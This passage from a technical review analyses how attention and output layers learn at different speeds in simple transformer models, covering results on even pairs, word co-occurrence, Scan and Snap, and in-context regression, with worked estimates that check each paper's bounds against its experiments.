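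With finite data, on the order of d ln d + (ln d)/ε strings are enough. The first two phases use the d ln d strings, because the model must distinguish the target's share in positive strings from every other symbol's share. The last phase uses a fresh batch of order (ln d)/ε. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, these expressions come to about 200 and 390, but the constants are large. For a success probability of at least 94%, the proof requires about 225,000 strings in the last batch alone. Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether the task requires d ln d strings.

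### Six tasks and six ways to train

The experiments covered six tasks: detecting one symbol, detecting at least one of two symbols (OR), detecting both of two symbols (AND), even pairs, single-location regression and an in-context bigram task. The bigram task requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Most runs used 50 symbols or dimensions, 12,500 training examples and random initial weights. The table gives average test accuracy over 50 seeds, except for regression, where it gives the test loss.

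| Training plan | One symbol | OR | AND | Even pairs | Bigram | Regression (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output step, attention step | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
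| Output step, attention step, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The same, starting from zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

On five of the six tasks, the three-phase plan matches joint training, and no shorter plan does so on all five. For detecting one symbol, taking an attention step before output training is worse than taking none (0.76 against 0.86). The early step turns attention away from the target, and output training then compensates with weights that are much too large.

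The perfect score after two steps depends on the step sizes. The experiments used a loss without the factor ½, so their step sizes must be doubled to compare them with the theorem's. In those units, the output step was 33, above the theorem's limit of 24.5, and the attention step was 1,000, far below the theorem's minimum. Starting from zero, an output step of 33 gives β_s = 1.33 and a value of 0.65 for the other symbols. Once attention is on s, the predictions are +0.33 for positive strings and −0.35 for negative ones, so both signs are correct. With an output step within the theorem's range, β_s stays below 1 after the first step and every prediction remains negative, so the model cannot classify correctly until the last phase.

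### The exception: detecting two symbols

One head cannot solve the AND task, so the model has four heads, two of which must attend to different targets. Here the three-phase plan reached 0.93 and attention-only training reached 0.94, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. Joint training reached 0.99.

Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads and random output weights, some head may favour a target symbol by chance. Its attention would then have a useful gradient from the start, without a prior update to the output layer. If so, the order of training matters most in models with few heads. Nobody knows how many heads are needed for attention to reliably learn first.

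The three-phase plan fell short because of its second head. In joint training, two heads each concentrated on one of the targets. In the three-phase plan, one head did, but the second reached an average attention gap (its attention on its preferred target minus its attention on the strongest other symbol) of only about 0.4, with large differences between runs. Part of this shortfall may come from shorter training. A single attention step was not enough for this task, so the plan used 1,250, while joint training and attention-only training each used 2,502.

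Starting from zero is worse still, at 0.68, because identical heads receive identical gradients and never separate. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed how small random differences between heads grow. In their task, one token in each sequence contains a signal, and the model has to return that token. The value matrix is correct from the start, so training attention alone is enough, unlike in the one-symbol task. All heads first align with the average signal, after a training time that does not depend on the dimension D. They separate only after a time of order ln D. For D = 10,000, the common alignment took about 1 unit of time and separation took about 10.

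### Does joint training follow the same order?

The three-phase theorem shows that one particular training schedule works, and the impossibility results exclude some other schedules. None of these results establishes what happens in ordinary training, in which all weights change at every step.

In the experiment with one target among 50 symbols, joint training followed the same order. The output weights separated first, and the attention gap reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. These two steps are convenient markers chosen for comparison, since joint training has no sharp phases. Unlike in the phased plan, the output weight of s overshot its ideal value and came back down while attention sharpened, as in the regression model of Zucchet and colleagues, and both parts settled at about the same time. The output layer also led on the other tasks, though only briefly on even pairs.

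The formula for the slope of α_s explains much of this, because under population loss it also holds for joint training from zero. While attention is nearly uniform, the lead of β_s grows like t/(d − 1), where t is training time. The slope for the score is this lead times a factor between about 1/d and 2/d, so the lead in the scores grows roughly like t²/d². Attention should therefore begin to move noticeably when t is about d. Each step in the experiment counts as two units of time, so for d = 50 this should happen at about step 25. By step 31 the estimated lead in the scores is about 1, enough to nearly triple the weight of s relative to any other symbol. This agrees well with the observed start at step 31, but results for one alphabet size cannot confirm that the delay is proportional to d. The theorem has similar scaling, since it requires η₁η₂ to exceed a multiple of d² ln(d/ε).

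In the same calculation, the loss falls from 1 to about 0.5 during those 31 steps, because all the output weights rise together and bring the predictions close to 0. So the delay in attention does not begin as a loss plateau. It is more visible in the accuracy, which in the experiments rises only once attention begins to saturate. Han and Ghoshdastidar think this may help explain abrupt learning in transformers.

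Studies of joint updates on other tasks, including the word co-occurrence analysis by Yang and colleagues, mostly support this order. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) study inputs in which a few of L tokens may contain a weak signal. They start all weights at zero and update them together, but only the output layer moves in the first step, because the gradient for attention is multiplied by the output weights. The output layer's alignment with the signal is weak and shrinks like 1/√L. In the second step the output weights are no longer zero, so attention gets a gradient, but that gradient can align it in the wrong direction, depending on the step sizes and the proportion of positive examples.

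*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) analyses two iterations of gradient descent on attention and the output layer together. With large steps, the model can fit noisy training labels and still classify new data well after those two iterations, while smaller steps take longer. Ordinary training differs greatly from this setup because it uses thousands of small steps. Han and Ghoshdastidar's analysis is also limited by merging the query and key matrices, since keeping them separate could delay attention further.

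## Even pairs and word co-occurrence: the effect of unequal step sizes

Training one layer at a time, as Han and Ghoshdastidar did, is the extreme case of unequal step sizes, because one step size is always zero. In joint training both are positive, and the course of training depends on their ratio r, the attention step size divided by the output step size.

In the regression model of Zucchet and colleagues, the score gap grew like half the square of the output weight while attention on the useful token was small. With unequal step sizes, the same calculation gives an extra factor of r. If the output layer gives the one useful token the value v and all other tokens the value zero, that token's attention score s is

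s = r·v²/2

In a context of 1,000 tokens, the useful token gets half of the attention when its score reaches 6.9. With equal step sizes, v has to reach 3.7 before this happens. If attention learns a hundred times more slowly, v has to reach 37, and if it learns a hundred times faster, v only has to reach 0.37.

In the regression model, the loss can hardly fall before attention sharpens, so r changes the length of the plateau. Repeating the earlier estimate with unequal step sizes gives a plateau of about 1.25·√d·T/√(η_out·η_att) steps, where η_out and η_att are the output and attention step sizes. Quadrupling either one halves the plateau. The estimate fails once r approaches 1/d, because noise from the other tokens stops the output layer from growing enough. On other tasks, the output layer can reduce the loss without much help from attention, and r then also affects how sharp attention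 eventually becomes.

### Even pairs: are the first and last letters equal?

In their 2025 study of formal languages, Huang and colleagues analysed joint training on the even pairs task. A string of a's and b's is positive if the pairs ab and ba together occur an even number of times. For example, aabba contains one of each, so it is positive. Each ab or ba marks a change of letter, and after an even number of changes the string ends on the letter it started with. The task is therefore to decide whether the first and last letters are equal.

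Uniform attention cannot solve this task because its output is an average of separate contributions from each letter. Whether an a at the front counts for or against a positive label depends on the last letter, so attention has to compare the two.

The model has one layer and a merged key-query matrix W, and the last letter supplies the query. Each combination of letter and position has its own vector, orthogonal to all the others. The output layer u assigns each vector an output weight, which the paper calls a "token score." W produces a raw attention score for each position, which the model divides by a fixed number λ before the softmax. All weights start at zero, and the training set contains all strings up to length L_max.

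Only the one-letter strings affect the first step. They are always labelled positive, and they raise the output weight of the first position by η/4. In longer strings, each letter occurs equally often at each position with both labels, so their contributions cancel. Without the one-letter strings, training would start at a stationary point and never leave it.

Attention has a gradient from the second step on. The first position pushes every output upwards, which is right for positive strings but wrong for negative ones. When the last letter is *a*, attention to the first position therefore rises if it holds an *a* and falls if it holds a *b*. Because outputs for negative strings are too high, the output weights of all later positions turn negative. The second position's weight falls fastest because that position occurs in every string of two or more letters.

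Huang and colleagues prove the following growth rates for this first phase:

| Quantity | Growth up to step t |
|---|---|
| Output weight of the first position | Θ(ηt) |
| Output weights of later positions | −Θ(η²t²) |
| Raw score differences between the first position and the others | at least Ω(η²t²) |

In the appendix, the last row has an extra factor of 1/L, where L is the string length. As in the regression model, the attention scores grow like the square of the leading output weight.

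The phase lasts until t₀ = O(1/(ηL_max)). By then, attention favours the first position over the second in positive strings and the reverse in negative ones. An output layer with weight +1 on the first position and −1 on the second would classify every string correctly, although the trained output layer may not do so yet.

In the second phase, attention hardly changes, and the output layer turns towards the maximum-margin separator, the set of output weights that leaves the most room between the two classes for its size. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) never reaches zero, so the output weights u keep growing. But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow, so the size of u increases only logarithmically.

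### Why attention is slower even with a larger step size

Huang and colleagues train the output layer with step size η and attention with ηλ until t₀, then use η for both. They say this schedule approximates a decaying step size or Adam.

Since λ is large in the theorem, attention seems to learn faster at first. But λ also enters in two other places. The gradient for W contains a factor of 1/λ, and the softmax receives W's scores divided by λ. The scores in the softmax therefore move with an effective step size of η/λ before t₀ and η/λ² after it. Attention is the slower part in both phases:

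| λ | Effective attention step before t₀ | Effective attention step after t₀ | Steps covered by the proof (L_max = 6, η = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | η/2 | η/4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | η/10 | η/100 | 4.9 |
| 18 | η/18 | η/324 | 7.2 |
| 36 | η/36 | η/1,296 | 11.4 |

The last column comes from the proof for the second phase, which holds only up to step T = (λ/2)^⅔/(ηL_max). T and t₀ both scale like 1/(ηL_max), so their ratio depends only on λ. If λ is eight times as large, the proof can show that attention stays still for four times as long relative to the first phase.

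However, a large λ keeps attention nearly uniform during the first phase. The theorem requires λ = Ω(L_max²), and under this condition the scores in the softmax change by at most order 1/L_max³ during that phase. With L_max = 6 and all hidden constants set to 1, the first letter of a six-letter positive string would get about 16.73% of the attention instead of the uniform 16.67%. This difference is enough to separate the classes in principle, but the output layer has to magnify it.

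The strings aa, bb, ab and ba give a lower bound on how fast the separator's size grows with λ. Under uniform attention, the attended averages of the two positive strings have the same sum as those of the two negative strings, so no output layer can separate them. When attention is slightly uneven, separating them requires output weights inversely proportional to the attention difference, which shrinks like 1/λ. The separator's size therefore grows at least in proportion to λ. The bound on the loss contains the square of this size, while the longer training time allowed by a larger λ reduces the bound only by a factor of λ^⅓. Huang and colleagues conclude that a large enough λ makes the loss as small as desired, but this follows only if the separator's size does not depend on λ.

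### Do the experiments match the theorem?

The main runs used L_max = 6, η = 0.1, λ = 2 and t₀ = 100. The loss fell quickly. The first position's output weight rose, while those of the second and third fell. Attention to the first letter rose in positive strings and fell in negative ones. The size of u began to grow logarithmically at about step 600.

These settings are formally compatible with the theorem because order notation hides constants, even though λ = 2 is far from L_max² = 36 and t₀ = 100 is far from 1/(ηL_max), which is 1.7 steps. A constant of 1/18 permits the first value, and a constant of 60 permits the second. Because the constants are unspecified, runs with a single value of L_max cannot confirm the scaling. The researchers also chose t₀ themselves, as the step at which they changed the step size, so the runs do not measure it.

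The proof does give an explicit constant for the second phase, but the resulting guarantee is too short to cover the experiment. At λ = 2, it ends after 1.7 steps, long before step 600. With the same η and L_max, λ would have to be about 13,700 for the guarantee to last that long. The first phase of the experiment also goes beyond the proof's approximations, which require ηt to be small, since ηt is 10 at step 100.

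The pattern therefore also occurs in runs outside the range of the proof. Huang and colleagues saw similar behaviour with λ = 10 and λ = 18, and with λ = 2 and a constant step size, so the switch at t₀ does not cause the two phases. They also report two phases for a four-layer nanoGPT model trained on Shakespeare. Testing the predicted phase lengths would require varying η and L_max and measuring when attention stops changing.

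The rate at which the loss falls also needs a correction. The paper's abstract gives it as O(1/t), but the theorem establishes only

loss = O(L_max·‖u*‖²/(η√t))

where ‖u*‖ is the separator's size. To reduce this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for O(1/t).

The square root comes from two conservative bounds in the proof. The model's output for each string, counted as positive when it has the right sign, is at least 5/6 of ‖u‖/‖u*‖, and that ratio is at least 3/5 of ln t, apart from a constant. Multiplying the two fractions gives a lower bound of ½ ln t on the output, again apart from a constant, and the logistic loss at ½ ln t is about 1/√t. If both fractions were close to 1, the rate would be close to 1/t, so the faster rate is plausible but unproven. The same calculation gives √η in the denominator instead of η, so the bound depends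 on the training time ηt, as expected for small steps.

### From even pairs to parity

Parity check asks whether a string contains an even number of b's. A transformer cannot solve it in general in a single pass, but it can by repeatedly comparing two letters. Huang and colleagues do this with a model already trained on even pairs. In each round, the model compares the first and last letters and appends an a if they are equal or a b if they differ, and then the first letter is dropped. For a string of L letters, the last letter appended after L − 1 rounds is a if the number of b's is even and b if it is odd. Given abb, the model first compares a with b and appends a b, which leaves bbb once the first letter is dropped. It then compares b with b and appends an a, so the number of b's is even. This is a form of chain of thought, in which a model writes down intermediate results and uses them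 as input.

They also trained a model directly on the steps of a chain of thought that keeps the whole string. With this loss alone, the gradient vanished because every training string had several letters, so the cancellation that affects longer strings in even pairs affected all of them. Adding even-pairs examples with shorter strings, including one-letter strings, solved the problem, and the two phases followed as before.

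### Word co-occurrence: unequal speeds with equal step sizes

A year earlier, Yang and colleagues had shown that attention can lag without a difference in step size. Their model is trained by gradient flow from random initialization to detect whether two words, such as "Bob" and "banana", both occur in a sequence. Half of the sequences contain both words, and the rest are split equally among sequences with only the first, only the second, and neither. Every sequence also contains one common word, like "the", and the remaining words are irrelevant.

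Unlike even pairs, word co-occurrence does not need selective attention. The output layer can give each target word +1 and use the common word as a threshold by giving it −1.5. The total is then +0.5 when both targets are present, −0.5 when one is missing and −1.5 when both are missing.

In the first phase, the model learns these three values. The target words' values rise immediately because both words are more frequent in positive sequences. The common word occurs equally often with both labels, so the two labels' contributions to its gradient nearly cancel at first. As the target words' values rise, errors shrink on positive sequences and grow on sequences with one target word. This imbalance pushes the common word's value down until the model classifies all training sequences correctly. The phase takes time of order 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the query, key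 and value vectors.

Attention has hardly moved by then because its gradients are far smaller. With the theorem's initialisation, and again up to logarithmic factors, the output for a target word grows at a rate of order m. At the start of the second phase, the raw score between the two target words grows at a rate of order 1/(L²√m), where L is the context length. A wider model therefore has a larger gap between the two rates, even though every weight has the same step size.

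In the second phase, the target words attend more to each other and less to the common word, and the values continue to grow. Yang and colleagues prove that the loss then becomes very small. This requires all four kinds of sequence to keep improving, which they show using a property they call automatic balancing of gradients. Suppose the errors on "Bob"-only sequences become larger than those on "banana"-only sequences. The value of "Bob" then grows more slowly than that of "banana", so the output for "Bob"-only sequences falls faster and their errors shrink again. A similar mechanism balances the common word against the two targets. As a result, the losses of all sequences fall at almost the same rate, and no group plateaus separately.

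Attention contributes very little to this result, and the output layer accounts for nearly all of it. By the end of training, the learned change in the raw score between the target words is of order 1/(L²m^1.5), while the random initial scores are of order 1/(L√m), about Lm times larger. Attention therefore moves in a useful direction but stays practically uniform.

The accompanying experiment used 60 sequences of five tokens, m = 128 and a step size of 0.01, and ran for 30,000 passes through the data. Attention scores stayed nearly constant in the first phase and changed visibly in the second. The theorem assumes that no irrelevant word occurs twice in the training set. The experiment could not satisfy this assumption because it would have needed 160 distinct irrelevant words, and its 64-dimensional token vectors allow only 61. The two phases can therefore occur even when some irrelevant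 words repeat.

In a later analysis, Huang and colleagues dropped random initial values and separate key and query matrices, but chose a task that uniform attention cannot solve. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) keeps separate key and query matrices and small initial weights. It also describes a stage in which the value and output weights grow before the key and query matrices, but this lag is partly an assumption of the analysis.

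### Scan and Snap: attention sharpens, then nearly freezes

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first of these analyses to make the ratio of step sizes central. It studies next-word prediction on very long sequences in a one-layer model without position information, where the output step size η_Y is much larger than the attention step size η_Z. It divides context words into distinct words, which occur with only one continuation, and common words, which occur with more than one. In an example from Vashisht and Ramaswamy, who later used similar data, "cat sat on the" leads to "mat" and "dog sat on the" leads to "rug". Here "cat" and "dog" are distinct words, while "sat" and "on" are common words.

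Starting from uniform attention, the scores of distinct words rise. If there is a single common word, its score falls (the conditions for several common words are more complicated). Frequent distinct words also gain on rare ones. Let ρ be the ratio between the attention on the most frequent distinct word and the attention on another distinct word. When the score of the most frequent word has risen by Δz,

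ρ² − 1 = (ρ₀² − 1)·exp(2Δz)

where ρ₀ is the ratio at the start. A word that begins with twice the attention of another has 5.6 times as much after its score has risen by 1.15. This is the scanning stage, in which attention drops the rarer words first.

The second stage begins when the output layer has learned to predict most next words. The error signal then shrinks, which also shrinks the gradient for attention. This stage begins after about 2K·ln M/η_Y steps, where K is the number of possible next words and M is the size of the vocabulary. For K = 10 and M = 1,000, this is about 280 steps with η_Y = 0.5 and about 1,400 with η_Y = 0.1.

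Tian and colleagues derived upper limits for the growth factor exp(2Δz) in both stages. Leaving out a constant that matters mainly at the start, they are

scanning: t·√(2η_Y·η_Z/K)

after the change: √(2K·η_Z/η_Y)·ln(M·η_Y·t/K)

During scanning, training ten times as long raises the limit tenfold, but after the change, another tenfold increase in training time raises it by only about 24% in the example. In this "snap", attention looks frozen but never completely stops changing.

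In these formulas, only the product of the two step sizes matters during scanning, as in the estimate for the regression plateau, while mainly their ratio matters afterwards. If η_Y falls to a quarter while η_Z stays the same, scanning lasts four times as long and the later limit roughly doubles. A fast output layer shortens training, but it also removes the error signal before attention has become very sharp.

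These formulas rest on strong simplifications, including a single common word and constant normalisation terms, but simulations with less restrictive data showed effects in the same direction. With two possible next words and 30 words in total, increasing η_Y from 1 to 10 at η_Z = 1 made training converge faster and left attention less concentrated. In larger simulations, once η_Y was more than about twice η_Z, raising it further made attention more spread out. Below that ratio, the assumption that the output layer learns much faster no longer holds.

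Tian and colleagues also trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In both, attention in the lowest layer became sparse and then froze even though the step size stayed constant, so freezing also occurs with real text. But these runs did not vary the ratio of step sizes, so they provide no evidence about how that ratio affects training on real text.

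### Without a faster output layer

The same group dropped the assumption of a fast output layer in *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They also added residual connections, which carry a token's own vector past the attention layer, and a layer of hidden units that can be nonlinear. They showed that under certain assumptions the attention scores follow directly from the weights of these units. Without the softmax denominator, each score equals half the sum of the squared weights for that token. This is s = r·v²/2 with r = 1, summed over the hidden units.

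With linear units, the weight v of a token then follows dv/dt = Δ·exp(v²/2), where Δ measures how often the token occurs and how well it predicts the target. The regression plateau before attention sharpens follows the same equation, with a different name for the constant. The weight of the token with the largest Δ goes to infinity while the other weights are still finite. At that point, a token with half as large a Δ has only reached v = 0.67, which corresponds to a score of 0.23. This model has no snap because it treats the error signal as constant, whereas in *Scan and Snap* the shrinking error slows attention down.

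With nonlinear units, each weight instead approaches a finite target μ, at a speed proportional to exp(μ²/2) near the end. A weight with target 2 converges about 4.5 times as fast as one with target 1. Attention therefore concentrates on the most frequent tokens first and later spreads to others. Tian and colleagues observed this pattern in models trained on WikiText and in the pretrained language models OPT and Pythia.

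Vashisht and Ramaswamy systematically varied the ratio of the step sizes, including cases where attention learns faster than the output layer. They trained models on four classes of sequences until the loss was at most 0.001. Raising the attention step size moved attention towards the informative tokens, whether the key-query and output-value matrices were merged or separate.

To find out why attention otherwise stops early, they fixed the share of attention on informative tokens and trained only the output and value matrices. With separate matrices, which learn faster as they grow, the loss came close to zero even at a share of 20%. Once the share reached 40%, adding a little more attention soon made almost no difference. With a merged matrix, the loss fell more slowly, and extra attention remained useful over a much wider range.

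They found similar effects on three real datasets in which annotations mark the relevant words: hate-speech detection, subject-verb agreement and question answering. Changing the relative step sizes altered how strongly attention concentrated on those words, but prediction accuracy stayed largely the same.

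## In-context regression with softmax attention: common features first, rare features later

In *Scan and Snap*, frequent words gained attention at the expense of rare ones. Frequency matters even more for in-context regression, where it largely determines how long each training phase lasts. Huang and colleagues analysed this task in 2023 and included the softmax, which earlier analyses had left out.

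### Regression as a lookup task

A prompt consists of N examples and a query. Each example pairs an input x with a label y, and the model has to predict the query's label. Every input is one of K features, v₁ to v_K, which are orthogonal unit vectors. The labels follow a linear rule, y = w·x, with a new random w for each prompt. Because the features are orthogonal, the label of one feature carries no information about the labels of the others. If the query is v₂, the model has to find the examples with input v₂ and copy their label.

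The model has one softmax layer and uses the labels themselves as values. Its merged key-query matrix Q starts at zero, so attention is uniform at first. Two kinds of attention score matter:

- A_k is the score that a query with feature k gives to examples with the same feature.
- B_k,n is the score that it gives to examples with a different feature n.

Let p_k be the frequency of feature k, a_n the total attention on examples with feature n, and S the sum of a_n² over all features other than k. In long prompts, each training step adds η times these amounts:

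A_k: p_k·a_k·[(1 − a_k)² + S]

B_k,n: p_k·a_n·[S − a_n − a_k(1 − a_k)]

A_k can only rise, while B_k,n can move either way. Which of the two leads, and how its growth behaves, determines the phase.

The update for A_k depends on the feature's frequency in two ways. It has a factor of p_k because only that share of queries has feature k, and a factor of a_k, the attention on matching examples, which also equals p_k when attention is uniform. A feature that is half as common therefore starts learning about a quarter as fast.

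### Equal frequencies

When all features are about equally common, training has two phases. In the first, A_k grows at a rate of order 1/K² and the other scores change at order 1/K³, until a constant share of the attention is on matching examples. In the second, the attention on them approaches 1 and the loss approaches its minimum. Huang and colleagues prove that the first phase takes at most order K² log K/η steps and the second at most order K log(Kε^(−1/2))/(εη), where ε is the remaining excess loss.

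Increasing K from 10 to 100 raises K² ln K from 230 to 46,000, or 200-fold. These are not step counts, because the bound omits a constant factor. And since it is only an upper bound, it does not prove that the loss visibly plateaus.

The equations can settle this in a simple case. If every feature makes up exactly 1/K of each prompt and the steps are small, symmetry leaves a single unknown, the attention a on matching examples:

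da/dt = a²(1 − a)³·K/(K − 1)²

Solving this equation gives actual times to compare with the bounds. The table uses units of training time, ε = 0.01, and hidden constants set to 1.

| | K = 10 | K = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for the first phase | 230 | 46,000 | 200-fold |
| Solved time until a = ½ | 144 | 11,300 | 79-fold |
| Bound for the second phase | 4,600 | 69,000 | 15-fold |
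| Solved time from a = ½ to a loss of 0.01 | 350 | 3,900 | 11-fold |

The logarithm in the first bound appears because the proof uses the slow initial growth rate for the whole phase. But growth speeds up as attention increases, and for large K the time is close to K². At K = 100, the bounds also make the first phase look shorter than the second, when it is almost three times as long.

The loss plateaus when K is large. Halfway to a = ½, it has fallen by only 2.5% with 100 features but by a quarter with 10, so the curve for 10 features would hardly look flat.

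Neither bound includes the context length N, but the proofs require N to be much larger than K³ so that the number of examples with each feature stays close to its expected value in nearly every prompt. The underlying lemma requires more than 20K³ examples, which is 20,000 for K = 10 and 20 million for K = 100. Fewer examples would be enough to keep the counts balanced. With 100 features and 100,000 examples, each feature would appear about 1,000 times, give or take 32.

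Once prompts are this long, adding examples doesn't change the share that match. Similarly, in the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues, repeating the relevant token B times shortened the plateau by replacing T with T/B. Here the corresponding ratio, of all examples to matching ones, is K. The time grows like K² instead of K because each feature is also the query in only one prompt out of K.

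### One common feature and many rare ones

Huang and colleagues then let one feature, v₁, make up a constant share of all tokens regardless of K, while each of the others has a frequency of order 1/K. Queries with the common feature have no slow initial phase. Uniform attention already puts a constant share on matching examples, so A₁ leads from the first step and only the convergence phase remains. That phase takes at most order log(ε^(−1/2))/(ηε) steps, independent of K.

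A query with a rare feature k goes through four phases:

| Phase | What drives it | State at the end | Longest duration, in order notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B_k,1 falls | B_k,1 is about −0.49 ln K | K^1.98 log K/η |
| 2 | The lead passes from B_k,1 to A_k | A_k is at least 0.5 ln K | K² log K/η |
| 3 | A_k rises quickly | A_k is at least ln K | K^1.5 log K/η |
| 4 | A_k rises ever more slowly | Excess loss is below ε | K log(Kε^(−1/2))/(εη) |

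At the start, the rare query puts most of its attention on the common feature, whose label is irrelevant to it. Reducing that attention lowers the loss fastest. If K = 100 and the common feature makes up half of all tokens, B_k,1 initially falls 20 times as fast as A_k rises.

A_k starts to change faster than B_k,1 because their rates depend on attention differently. B_k,1 falls at a rate proportional to a₁², the square of the attention on the common feature, while A_k grows at a rate proportional to a_k, the attention on the matching examples. The rates match when a₁² is about a_k, or 1/K. With 100 features, this happens when the common feature still has about 10% of the attention and the matching examples have 1%. For the rest of the second phase, B_k,1 stays between −0.51 ln K and −0.49 ln K.

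In the third phase, A_k grows faster the larger it gets, because more attention on the matching examples increases its gradient. By the fourth phase, matching examples have a constant share of the attention, and A_k's growth slows again because the error is shrinking.

In the example with 100 features, the loss on rare queries starts at 0.62. This is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero, because half of the prediction comes from an unrelated label. The loss then falls to about 0.5 as the model learns to ignore the common feature, and stays there until A_k starts to grow rapidly. Half of all queries are rare, so the total loss stays near 0.25 during this plateau.

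Solving the equations for the example shows that rare features take longer, which the upper bounds alone cannot prove. The loss on common queries reaches 0.01 after about 80 units of time, whereas a rare query takes roughly 25,000 to put even half of its attention on matching examples. Most of this delay comes from the feature's rarity rather than from competition with a common feature. The total bound for a rare feature has the same order as the bound for balanced data.

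The conference version of the paper adds simulations with three features and 60 examples per prompt. Huang and colleagues trained on 300 prompts for 400 epochs (passes through the data), using Adam with a step size of 0.002. When the features had frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the error on the common feature fell almost to zero early, while the errors on the two rare features fluctuated at first and reached zero much later. With equal frequencies, all three errors fell together.

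The attention patterns also support the proposed order of the phases. For queries with the second feature, attention on the common feature fell between epochs 10 and 100, while attention on the third feature rose. If growth in A₂ had caused this change, attention on both would have fallen. By epoch 150, attention on the second feature was rising and attention on the other two was falling, as expected once growth in A₂ dominates.

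These runs used Adam and a larger model with a feedforward network and layer normalisation, so the sequence of phases seems to hold under some changes to the set-up. But K was always 3, so the runs cannot test how the phase lengths depend on K, and the exponents in the bounds remain untested.

Huang and colleagues suggest stopping training early when the goal is to learn dominant features quickly. By the same calculation, however, a model stopped at that point would still do about as badly on rare queries as one that always predicts zero.

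### Nonlinear functions: flat and steep

Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, replaced the linear rule with a broad class of functions and no longer required orthogonal features. All features are again about equally common. Three constants enter their results:

- L limits how steeply the function can change. The paper calls it a measure of curvature, but it is a limit on slope.
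- Δ is the typical distance between two features.
- δ is the tolerance on feature counts. A feature with frequency p_k appears between (p_k − δ)N and (p_k + δ)N times in a prompt.

The labels of two features typically differ by about LΔ, so the squared loss and its gradient scale as L²Δ². With a fixed step size, doubling the function's steepness L makes early learning four times faster. Much of L's effect is therefore equivalent to increasing the step size, and doubling every label in the linear task would also speed up learning this way.

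Li and colleagues distinguish a flat regime, where L is at most of order 1/(Δδ), from a sharp regime, where L is larger. In the flat regime, attention grows quickly at first and then steadily. They give the total training time as order K log(K/ε)/(ηδ²L²Δ²) for a final loss of order ε². The sharp regime takes longer because a small amount of misplaced attention still causes a large error when labels differ greatly. Attention therefore has to concentrate further after its gradient has become small, which adds a slow final phase and brings the total to order K log(KLΔ/ε)/(ηεδ²L²Δ²). The extra factor 1/ε is 100 when ε = 0.01. Large gradients can also force a smaller η, which lengthens training further.

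The formula for the first phase of both regimes, K log K/(ηL²Δ²), has one fewer factor of K than the formula for the linear case. The proof treats attention on the matching examples as constant throughout this phase, although it starts at about 1/K. Substituting 1/K into the same paper's gradient formula restores the missing factor, which makes the estimate 100 times larger when K = 100.

The contrast between log(1/ε) and 1/ε should also be interpreted with care, because the gradient formula implies that growth slows with the square of the attention still missing in both regimes, so the remaining loss eventually falls only like K/t. The flat-regime formula can still hold as an upper bound because K must be at least of order 1/ε, and δ must be below about 1/K to guarantee that every feature appears. The factor 1/δ² is then already at least of order 1/ε².

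The experiments used cosine functions, with K = 4, N = 100 and Δ = 3. At L = 0.1, the loss fell to about 1.0 by epoch 40 and close to zero by epoch 250. At L = 1, it fell to about 0.6 by epoch 30 and 0.1 by epoch 110, then fell slowly towards zero until about epoch 200. Li and colleagues count two phases at L = 0.1 and three at L = 1. They found the same pattern with random quadratic functions whose inputs did not come from a finite list.

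Neither cosine run began with a plateau, which is unsurprising because uniform attention already puts a quarter of the weight on the right feature. The theorem also does not cover these runs. With these values, δ has to be at least 0.89, which is larger than the feature frequency of 0.25, so the balance condition would allow a feature to be missing.

### Several heads and several tasks

Huang and colleagues trace the long wait to rare features, and in their model Q can start at exactly zero. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which the wait comes from small initial weights. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, so practically none of them ever matches the query exactly. Each label is noisy and has several components. Component i is a separate linear regression task that depends on its own d_i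 of the d input dimensions.

The model has at least as many attention heads as tasks, with separate key, query, value and output matrices. Chen and colleagues initialize these matrices to align with the task directions, and prove that gradient flow preserves this alignment. Two numbers then describe what a head does for a task. Its attention strength ω determines how much more attention it gives to inputs similar to the query, and its output weight μ scales the result.

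During the warm-up, the loss falls slowly. All heads start with the same small attention strength, ω = ω₀, but for each task one head has a larger output weight μ than the rest. A larger μ makes ω grow faster, and vice versa, so the gap between this head and the others widens. The heads also interfere with one another, but while attention is nearly uniform, the interference affects them all about equally and does not change their ranking.

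In the emergence phase, the leading head takes over its task and the loss drops quickly. The length of the wait follows from one approximation. The output weight adjusts much faster than attention, and it soon settles at a value proportional to ω. While ω is small, this leaves

dω/dt = λTω²/(φ√d_e)

Here λ is the signal strength of the task, T is the context length, d_e is the width of the keys and queries, and φ is 1 plus the ratio of noise to signal. (Time is in units that Chen and colleagues rescale by a factor of 2d.) The solution goes to infinity at

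t₀ = φ√d_e/(λTω₀)

At half of this time, ω has only doubled. At nine tenths of it, ω is ten times its initial value, which is still small if ω₀ is small enough. With d_e = 30, T = 100, λ = 1 and no noise, t₀ is 5.5 for ω₀ = 0.01 and 55 for ω₀ = 0.001. Noise as strong as the signal doubles t₀. Tasks with different signals or noise levels therefore emerge at different times.

The theorem bounds this time from both sides. Until shortly before t₀, the loss on the task stays above a constant fraction of the loss of a model that outputs zero. Shortly after t₀, it is within a constant factor of the lowest loss a single head can achieve.

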